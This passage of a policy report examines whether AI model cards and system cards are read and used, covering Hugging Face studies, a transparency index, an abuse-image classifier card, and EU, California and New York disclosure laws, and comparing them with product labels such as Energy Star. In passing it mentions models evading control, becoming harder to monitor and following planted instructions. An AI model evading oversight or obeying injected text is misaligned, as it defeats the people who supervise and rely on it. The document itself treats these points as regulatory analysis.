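The average card had 191 words, so a typical system card today is about 160 times as long. Software searched each card for the standard sections:

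| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about how they had built the model, and much less about where it failed. When they gave test results, they tended to give one average for everybody, although model cards were meant to show separate results for different groups of people. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that model-building software had apparently written automatically, so developers wrote at most 97 of these sections themselves.

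Liang and colleagues then tested whether a better card attracts users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, while one of Tesco's carbon footprints took several months. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

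The results were mixed. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a plausible range from 11% to 48%, while the comparison group did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within three weeks of both, and it should have affected the comparison group too. With so few models, chance is at least as likely an explanation. Even the rise in the second batch doesn't show that users learned about a model's weaknesses, since a fuller page may only have made the model look more professional.

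Cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on the site had a card in January 2026, and 376 of those cards included information on safety. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms on its card, while the developer mattered much more. They concluded that demand from users does not drive safety documentation.

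That conclusion is a little too strong, because counting terms is a crude way to measure quality and the comparison covers only popular models. It excludes the obscure ones, which Liang and colleagues found to have the thinnest cards. Still, if developers chose models for their safety documentation, the top 500 should show some sign of it.

Interviews also suggest that developers and researchers get their information elsewhere. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes how eight computer scientists chose AI models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, five considered cost, and four tried several models to see which worked. Only one mentioned consulting the supplier's documentation, specifically the technical guide to using the model. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but this group was better able than most people to understand a system card.

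### Do business buyers ask?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it might be expected to ask harder questions than a consumer. The 2025 Transparency Index seems to support this:

| Main customers | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68.0 |
| Both | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30.3 |
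| Consumers | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers want assurances about training data and risks, whereas consumers can do little with this information. They offer this as one possible explanation and did not survey buyers. IBM advertises its models on "enterprise-grade trust", so its marketing staff, at least, believe that buyers care.

Submitting a report to the index tends to raise a company's score, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. All four business-facing companies submitted their own reports, but so did Google, OpenAI and Meta, which averaged 36, barely half the business-facing companies' average.

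But the pattern depends on three companies. Amazon scored lower than Google, although the index counts Amazon as selling its model only to businesses. In 2023 Amazon scored 12 and AI21 Labs 25, two of the three lowest scores that year. If they were already selling mainly to businesses, their customers had not yet got them to disclose much.

The categories are also rough. A company counts as serving both groups if it has a mobile app and sells access to its model over the internet. All seven companies in the middle row therefore have business customers, but those customers have evidently not persuaded them to disclose much. Meta counts as consumer-facing because it had only an app, although many developers build on its Llama models.

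The subjects that companies disclose provide another test of the explanation. Writer earned every point for computing, which includes energy and water use, but only 40% of the points for risks, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned 60%. A buyer worried about liability would presumably want Writer to disclose more about risks than about computing. Disclosure about training data fits the explanation better. IBM and AI21 Labs disclosed far more than OpenAI or Google about how they acquired their data, which might matter to a buyer who fears a copyright claim.

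IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may instead be open because they are trying to win customers from better-known rivals, or because they have fewer secrets that a rival would want. A large buyer can also get answers privately, under a confidentiality agreement, which would not raise a supplier's score. So it remains plausible that these companies are open because business buyers ask for information, but confirming this would take evidence from the buyers.

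### Rivals, journalists and regulators

The best evidence that people read AI documentation comes from those who follow AI for a living. Developers such as SpaceXAI take rivals' test scores from their cards, and newsletter writers and bloggers review major cards at length. A card with a few hundred careful readers could still inform many thousands of people.

These readers can also get developers to publish more. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. The index then included a question about this, and 8 of the 13 companies scored in 2025 now describe their measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some of the disclosures were a direct result of the index.

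There is less evidence about regulators. British lawmakers complained when Google's card was late, so they had at least noticed. Regulators can often demand fuller information in private, so they may have little need for the public version.

### A card with error rates

The clearest case of a document that readers can act on is a model card for a much narrower product, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 16 November 2026). Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method can't find new ones. A classifier estimates how likely a new image is to show abuse, and the platform decides how high the estimate must be before a person reviews the image.

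That threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day, of which 100 show abuse. At a low threshold, the classifier finds 85% of these but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless images. At a high threshold it finds 70% and flags one harmless image in 10,000. If a reviewer can check 500 images a day, the choice looks like this:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
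|---|---|---|
| Abuse images found | 85 | 70 |
| Harmless images flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Reviewers needed | About 20 | About 2 |

These numbers are made up, but a platform needs the real ones to decide how many reviewers to hire and to estimate how many abuse images it will miss. It also needs to know how common abuse images are among its own uploads. At the low threshold, fewer than 1% of the flags on this platform would be correct, compared with more than 99% in a test set where half the images showed abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI's card explains this difference. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, ROOST's review tool.

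OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool but find about as many abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, so the same reviewers could cover nearly twice as many uploads.

The card also gives results by age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss images of Black children. A platform that knows this can lower its threshold, hire more reviewers or add another tool, and OpenAI's customers can press the company to close the gap.

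Before this card, safety teams had little information to work with. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in April that organisations "routinely give up" on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. This comes from their own experience, and they have long campaigned for such cards. François is ROOST's founding president, and Mitchell led the team that invented model cards. But other developers have asked for similar information. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer asks how to choose thresholds for a general content filter, and a reply urges OpenAI to publish the threshold it uses.

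François and colleagues think model cards spread in other areas of AI because hundreds of competing models had to win developers' trust, while fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse images. The evidence from Hugging Face only weakly supports their explanation of why the cards spread. Their explanation of why the cards haven't spread among these classifiers is more convincing, because the first company to publish its error rates invites criticism that rivals avoid by publishing nothing. OpenAI's figure for Black children looks bad, but nobody outside the other companies can say whether their classifiers do better.

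Coop shows a space for a model card beside every outside tool it connects to, even if the maker has not supplied one. This may make missing documentation harder to overlook, because a safety team choosing a classifier will see the blank, whereas few shoppers notice that a yoghurt has no Nutri-Score.

François and colleagues also answer the objection that publishing weaknesses helps offenders avoid detection. They argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a platform should have several layers of protection. This is a reasonable defense of publishing broad error rates, but publishing a precise description of which images go undetected would be harder to defend.

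The classifier card is useful partly because the buyer controls the threshold. A bank that reads that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated "High" but not "Critical" for biological weapons has no comparable setting to change, and can only decide whether to use the model. Some parts of a general system card are more practical. For example, a company that learns how often a model follows planted instructions can limit what the model may do without a person's approval.

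Buyers also have few other ways to get the classifier's error rates. A company choosing a model to summarise contracts can try three of them on its own contracts in an afternoon, and will learn more than it would from any card. A platform can't do this with abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. Documentation is most useful when it covers what buyers can't safely or legally test themselves.

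The card is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to know whether it has changed what platforms do. No platform appears to have reported setting a threshold because of it.

### If nobody can show that a card is useful

Unlike Tesco and Migros, AI developers don't write their documentation mainly for shoppers or have to print it on packaging. Consumer indifference is therefore a smaller threat to system cards than it was to product labels, although it may help explain why consumer-facing companies disclose so little.

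A recent American case suggests that doubts about professional readers may be more dangerous. From January 2025, certified hospital record software had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several of these facts, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks and how well it performed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

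On 26 October 2026 the federal health IT office, ONC, finalised a rule that drops the requirement. When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC made the proposal within about a year of the requirement taking effect, which left researchers little time to demonstrate clinical utility. A test of clinical utility could also miss the main benefit, because a hospital committee might read the 31 facts once and decide not to buy a tool without doctors ever knowing.

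*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the claimed savings for the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 requirements for certified software. It removed only 14 of those 34, but still dropped the AI model cards.

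## What must AI developers now publish by law?

The American health IT office dropped its model cards less than two years after requiring them. Other governments have passed laws requiring developers of large AI models to document them. The EU's AI Act has required this since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

These laws differ in what they require developers to publish. In the EU, every developer must publish a summary of its training data, but most other information goes to regulators and business customers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a public report on catastrophic risks but nothing about training data, which California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. None of these laws requires developers to publish error rates for different groups of people, which were the main point of the original model card.

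### Three documents for different readers

The AI Act calls the models behind chatbots and similar products "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the foundation models of the transparency index. The Act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, makes their developers adopt a copyright policy and write three documents:

| Document | Who gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
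| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | How the developer trained and tested the model, with the test results |
| Information for downstream firms | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | What the model can and can't do, and how to integrate it |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | The content used to train the model, on an official template |

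The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Developers must give business customers facts that the public may never see. The minimum list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes the model's architecture and its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), but no test results. Developers must also tell these customers enough for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. They may protect trade secrets, though, and the Act doesn't say whether that protection or the duty to inform customers takes priority when they conflict.

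A developer can't opt out, as Danone did when Actimel's scores fell, but it can avoid some of the paperwork by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence and publishing the parameters, architecture and usage information. It then has to write only the training summary, unless the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of those models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

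### A common form that the public doesn't see

The EU has gone further than the American states towards a common format. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until Europe has a formal technical standard. Those that don't sign it must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

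The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, on which every signatory records the same information about its model's size, inputs and outputs, distribution, training, data, computing power and energy use. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this information. So the AI Office can ask for energy figures like those AI21 Labs stopped publishing, but a customer comparing two chatbots can't.

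The form doesn't require developers to run the same tests, but the Act lets the Commission set methods of measurement, particularly for computing power and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". A single official method would prevent mix-ups like the one over Walkers' crisps.

The public summary of training content has its own compulsory template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Developers must use the template to name large public data sets and the websites that supplied the most scraped material, among other things. SpaceXAI's statement that it had secured "the necessary rights" to its data would not provide this information.

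Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher in the 2025 index than those that had not, but the code may not be the cause. The team finalised its scores before October 2025, when the legal duties were at most about two months old. The completed forms go to authorities and customers, so they can't count towards a public index. Most of the difference came from what companies disclosed about the use of their models, such as usage policies, whereas the form deals mainly with how companies built the models. Companies that already had people working on disclosure were also probably more willing to sign the code and answer the index team's questions.

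### What the simplification package delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the documentation duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps to choose job applicants, but did not change those for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for most high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The deadline for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules is August 2028.

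The delay may permanently exempt some products. A high-risk system that goes on sale before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready, much as France had lacked the databases for its carbon labels. The package now requires the Commission to request unified standards, so that a company can satisfy the AI Act and the older product rules together.

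The package also lets more companies use simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, and outside certifiers have to accept this documentation. Small firms could already use it. Companies with fewer than 750 employees now can too, if their annual turnover is no more than €150 million or their balance sheet total is no more than €129 million.

One rule for ordinary users did start on time. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A plain notice like this had no detectable effect on trust in the flattering chatbot, but it may still help people who would otherwise think they were writing to a person.

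### The first questions from Brussels

The AI Office spent the first year of the rules for general-purpose AI helping developers to comply, especially those that had signed the code. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

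The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. His firm represents such developers, so he has seen the change from their side.

Early compliance with the requirement to publish the one public document, a summary of training data, was poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that many developers had published only cursory summaries, or none. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or answered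 informal questions about copyright.

The 30 companies have not necessarily broken the publication rules. Some may have published the form but ignored a letter, and developers have until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before the duties began. Virkkunen did not name the companies. A developer that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

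The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many safety incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

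The EU has an authority that can check what developers write, but it has mostly been asking them to write more. Uuk also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to become able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

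That should be easier than checking energy labels, because national inspectors face two million registered appliance models, while the AI Office deals with far fewer companies, each with a few important models. The Office can also bring in independent experts. A regulation in force since 10 August, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, sets out how the Commission selects these experts for its evaluations and how developers must give access to their models.

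### California's transparency report

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a "frontier model", a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The training compute AI21 Labs published in 2024 was about 170 times smaller. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its release.

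For a developer with annual revenue of up to $500 million, the report needs only seven facts:

- the developer's website;
- a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

Above $500 million, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It must publish that framework too, and explain any material change to it within 30 days.

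"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, probably wouldn't count.

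SB 53 lets a developer put the required facts in its system card, so for companies that already published system cards, the law mainly removed the choice to stop. It requires far less than the 200 or more pages that Anthropic publishes. It doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how it must report them, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could say so.

Nobody has to approve the report. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant report, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a developer with lower revenue that published nothing would face no fine under it.

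The Attorney General is most likely to learn of a false report from someone inside the company. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating, when violations are reported, against employees who work on critical safety risks. This check is useful because outsiders often can't repeat the tests, but it works only if an employee is willing to come forward.

A developer can avoid the public report by using a model only inside the company. It must then send summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

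California had considered stronger rules. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that initial proposals included third-party audits. A California Assembly analysis lists other concessions, including the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly independent audit as a requirement of the December version. The amended text that Hochul signed in March 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not require an audit. Its transparency report requirement copies California's almost word for word, with the same thresholds for computing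 power and revenue.

New York makes its disclosure system harder to leave by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of enforcement costs. They must renew the statement at least every two years, and each day without one can cost a developer $1,000. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models.

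A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can write detailed rules and consider additional publication requirements, so the state could create a common reporting format without passing another law.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
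| Maximum penalty for large developers | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Common format | Template for training data; form for code signatories | List of topics | List of topics, which the regulator may extend |
| Common tests | None | None | None |
| Who can check | AI Office, which can test the model | Attorney General, by suing | Attorney General, by suing; a new state office writes the rules |

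For a large developer, the maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. A developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $20 billion earns in about 26 minutes. The Californian fine may still deter, since a lawsuit by the Attorney General over a false safety report would harm a developer's reputation more than the fine would harm its finances.

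### Better models, fewer operations

California's SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later training as well as the original run. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in his December post on measuring capabilities that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted operations as the law does, SB 53 did not require reports on those models, and Anthropic's cards for them would have been voluntary.

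As refrigerators improved, they filled the top classes of the EU's label. Progress in AI can instead take capable models outside the law, because developers need fewer computing operations to reach a given ability while the legal threshold stays fixed. To address this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

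The threshold also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has broken the law. SpaceXAI dated its Grok 4.5 card six days after the press reported on the model and its price. If the model was above the threshold and customers could already use it, the card was late, unless SpaceXAI had published the required facts elsewhere or the date belonged to a later version. Few companies publish the number of operations, which would help show whether a model is above the threshold.

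### Three bills in Congress

There is no federal equivalent of the state reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York reports could continue.

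The bills would affect documentation mainly by changing who checks it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a regulator would presumably have to read the developer's evidence first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

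Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Small firms, box-ticking and trade secrets

The state laws exempt nearly all small firms, which largely answers the objection that documentation burdens them. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. At the illustrative cost of $2 million for a system card, a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4% of its annual revenue on each one. The EU requires more of small developers, since even an open-source project must publish the training summary if it provides a general-purpose model. But it scales the technical documentation to a model's size and risk, according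 to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*.

The complaint that the laws reward paperwork is harder to answer. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York responded by matching its law to California's. This simplified compliance for developers but did not specify any tests.

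Both states make developers liable for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives the promises in them some force but also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A court may have to decide how much difference that makes.

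Both systems also protect developers' trade secrets. EU officials must keep the technical documentation confidential. In California and New York, a developer may redact its public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

This seems a fair answer to developers who fear that rivals will copy their methods, since a regulator can read what competitors can't. It helps customers less, because they have to trust that the regulator reads it. The American laws don't require anyone to read the unredacted text, so it may stay unread in the developer's files for the full five years.

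## Which label designs last, and which would last for AI?

Some labels have survived attempts to end them, including Energy Star, the American mark for efficient products, which the government tried to eliminate in 2025.

### How Energy Star survived

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992 for computers and monitors. The mark now covers more than 70 product types, as well as homes, offices and factories. Early in 2025 the press reported that the agency planned to eliminate the programme, and President Trump's budget proposal that year included no money for it. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that he supported privatising it, according to Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026).

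Most of the people who wanted the government to stop running Energy Star came from conservative and libertarian groups. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation argued that Consumer Reports already rates many products without government help, and that a private company would replace Energy Star if people found it useful enough.

Businesses didn't want a replacement for Energy Star. In April 2025 over a thousand companies, campaign groups and local governments wrote to the administration asking it to keep the programme, Michigan Public reported. Mother Jones' *The Unlikely Coalition Fighting to Keep Energy Star Labels on Your Appliances* (2025) lists the American Chemistry Council, which regularly fights the EPA over power plants, among the label's supporters, alongside the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and bakers and hot tub makers. More than 30 trade groups also urged Congress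 not to let private efforts replace the label, as E&E News' *Businesses to lawmakers* reported.

In early 2026 Congress passed a budget law that gives the EPA "not less than $33,024,000" for Energy Star, and Trump signed it. That is slightly more than the EPA's $32.1 million in 2024, but well below its $44.2 million in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026).

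Weeks later, DOE and EPA (2026) signed an agreement that made the Department of Energy the lead agency for Energy Star. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE’s Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* notes that the department already wrote the test procedures behind the mark, so the move makes some sense. The transition should be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). In *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, Freedman (2026) reports one supporter's view that the department has already done well running a similar partnership for efficient buildings.

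ENERGY STAR's funding has not moved to the DOE yet. The House of Representatives' proposal for 2027 still sends about $33 million through the EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*. A coalition letter published by ASHRAE (2026) asked for $36 million, whichever agency gets it. Supporters planned to press for the funding in the session after the November elections, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *RER and Broad Coalition Urge Congress to Direct ENERGY STAR Funding*.

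### Why businesses defended it

Many organisations use Energy Star in ways that don't depend on shoppers noticing the logo. *Federal Requirements for the Procurement of Energy-Efficient Products* explains that a 2005 law requires federal agencies to buy products with the mark or an official equivalent. The Maryland Energy Administration lists mortgages that can pay for certified appliances.

Energy Star also provides Portfolio Manager, a free tool that tracks a building's energy use. Almost 50 cities and counties and a few states use it to check whether buildings comply with local rules. The Real Estate Roundtable, which represents property owners, says apartment owners with some government-backed mortgages pay less for mortgage insurance if they use it. Paula Cino of the National Multifamily Housing Council said the tool had no adequate replacement. The council defended Energy Star even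 though it had asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to roll back a long list of efficiency standards.

Zeldin doubted the EPA's estimate of the money the mark saves. The agency's staff had published five pages of notes on their method, but supporters' figures vary. A draft of the April letter, the Alliance to Save Energy's *Ensuring the Future of the ENERGY STAR Program* (2025), gives consumer savings of $350 per federal dollar, and ASME cites about $900. Dividing the letter's $40 billion in yearly savings by the $32 million program budget gives $1,250 per federal dollar.

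This uncertainty matters little to the budget argument because the programme is cheap. If the mark caused only 1% of the claimed savings, it would still save $400 million a year, about 12 times the programme's federal budget. Higher appliance prices and makers' testing costs would reduce those savings.

One study cited by Mother Jones found that rents rise after an office building earns the Energy Star label, although its utility costs don't change. The owner then has a reason to defend Energy Star whether or not it cuts energy use.

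The mark survived, but it is weaker. Certification of new products slowed as staff left, and the EPA has not updated any product specification since early 2025. The agency normally reviews a specification once certified products reach half the market, or about 35% for long-lived appliances. Without those reviews, a growing number of ordinary products will qualify, as happened with the EU's old A+++ scale.

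### Two food labels that companies can't drop

The Nutrition Facts panel on American packaged food has lasted longer than most of the labels that critics consider better designed. Congress required it in a 1990 law, and it has appeared on packages since 1994. The Food and Drug Administration redesigned it in 2016, with larger type for calories and a new line for added sugars.

The trans fat line was one reason many makers changed their oils, which is some evidence that the panel changes food. The rest of the panel gives figures without a grade or a limit, and Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that this design does little to make companies change their recipes. The design may also help explain why the panel has lasted, since companies have little reason to fund an expensive lobbying campaign against a table that makes no product look bad.

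Chile's octagons are a harder test, because a warning can only hurt sales. They have been on packets since June 2016, and by 2020 far fewer of the best-selling products exceeded the limits. The government tightened the limits in three steps set in advance, so companies knew how strict the final limits would be. A company that disliked them could not remove the label the way Danone did with Actimel.

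Ecuador's compulsory traffic-light label suggests that a law can put a label on every packet even if the label has little effect on what people buy.

### A mark without products

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary logo for internet-connected home devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs it. Its rules protect against cheating better than Energy Star's did at the same age. The FCC's 2024 order requires an accredited laboratory to test each product and provides for a public registry, audits and checks on products after they go on sale.

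No product carries the Cyber Trust Mark yet. The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because the programme's lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China. UL Solutions resigned on 19 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, thought the FCC could have solved the problem without a pause.

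In April 2026 the FCC chose a non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, as the replacement. Its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), commits no federal money. The administrators must share the costs, and ioXt accepts the risk of a loss. In August the FCC conditionally approved two more administrators (*Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026).

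Manufacturers also have a reason to hesitate. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC gave them no legal protection, so a company could still be sued if hackers broke into a device with the mark. Wiley adds that the security requirements, test methods and registry remain unsettled.

The FCC has resumed work on the Cyber Trust Mark. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the agency's open questions, including what should happen when an administrator withdraws. The public can comment until 23 December. Commissioner Olivia Trusty wants labels on products in 2027, which would be at least three and a half years after the program's announcement.

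### Which features protect a label

Energy Star, the food labels and the EU energy label share many features, but some were added late and others also appeared in schemes that failed.

A legal requirement stops individual companies from dropping a label they dislike, but a new administration can end the requirement. The hospital software cards were compulsory until the government dropped the rule. Energy Star has lasted even though it has always been voluntary.

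A shared test makes products comparable, but it doesn't ensure that a label lasts. Companies left Nutri-Score even though every score came from the same formula. A poor test can also end a label, as happened with the EU's label for vacuum cleaners.

The EU energy label lasted from 1995 to 2021 without a proper reset of its scale, so resets don't explain why it survived, only how useful it was. In a voluntary scheme, a reset may push companies out. Danone dropped Nutri-Score from some products when the formula changed, whereas biscuit makers in Chile, where labels are mandatory, had to adjust.

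Until 2011, Energy Star largely relied on companies to vouch for their own products. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, obtained the mark for fake products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Now a recognised laboratory must test a product before it gets the mark. Laboratories also retest some models every year at the manufacturers' expense, and must choose at least half of these models at random.

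That mark had already lasted 19 years with weak checks. The Cyber Trust Mark was designed with strong checks, but it was paused because of the company in charge of them. Checks make a label more accurate, but they also make it depend on whoever carries them out.

The EU label existed for more than 20 years before its product registry opened, and the Cyber Trust Mark has not reached shops despite its planned registry. A registry is mainly useful for spotting when too many products are in the top class or when documents are missing.

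Labels need low costs to last, but low costs aren't enough. Energy Star's federal budget is about 11 cents for each of the 300 million certified products Americans buy in a year, while each of Tesco's carbon footprints took months to calculate. But a Nutri-Score costs almost nothing to calculate, and Migros still decided the benefits were too small.

Labels have lasted best when they are used by more than just shoppers. Energy Star's defenders were mostly businesses that would have lost a purchasing rule, a selling point or a tool. Public recognition probably helped too, since almost 90% of Americans recognise the logo, but companies and cities ran the organised campaign to defend it. The mark ended in the EU in February 2018, when an agreement covering office equipment expired. This fits the pattern because the mark had a much narrower role there, though the EU may have had other reasons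 to let it lapse.

These outside uses keep a label from being abandoned but don't ensure that it is updated. Four EU countries use the energy label to decide which heating systems get a lower tax rate, but the EU has missed its deadline for reviewing most heating labels.

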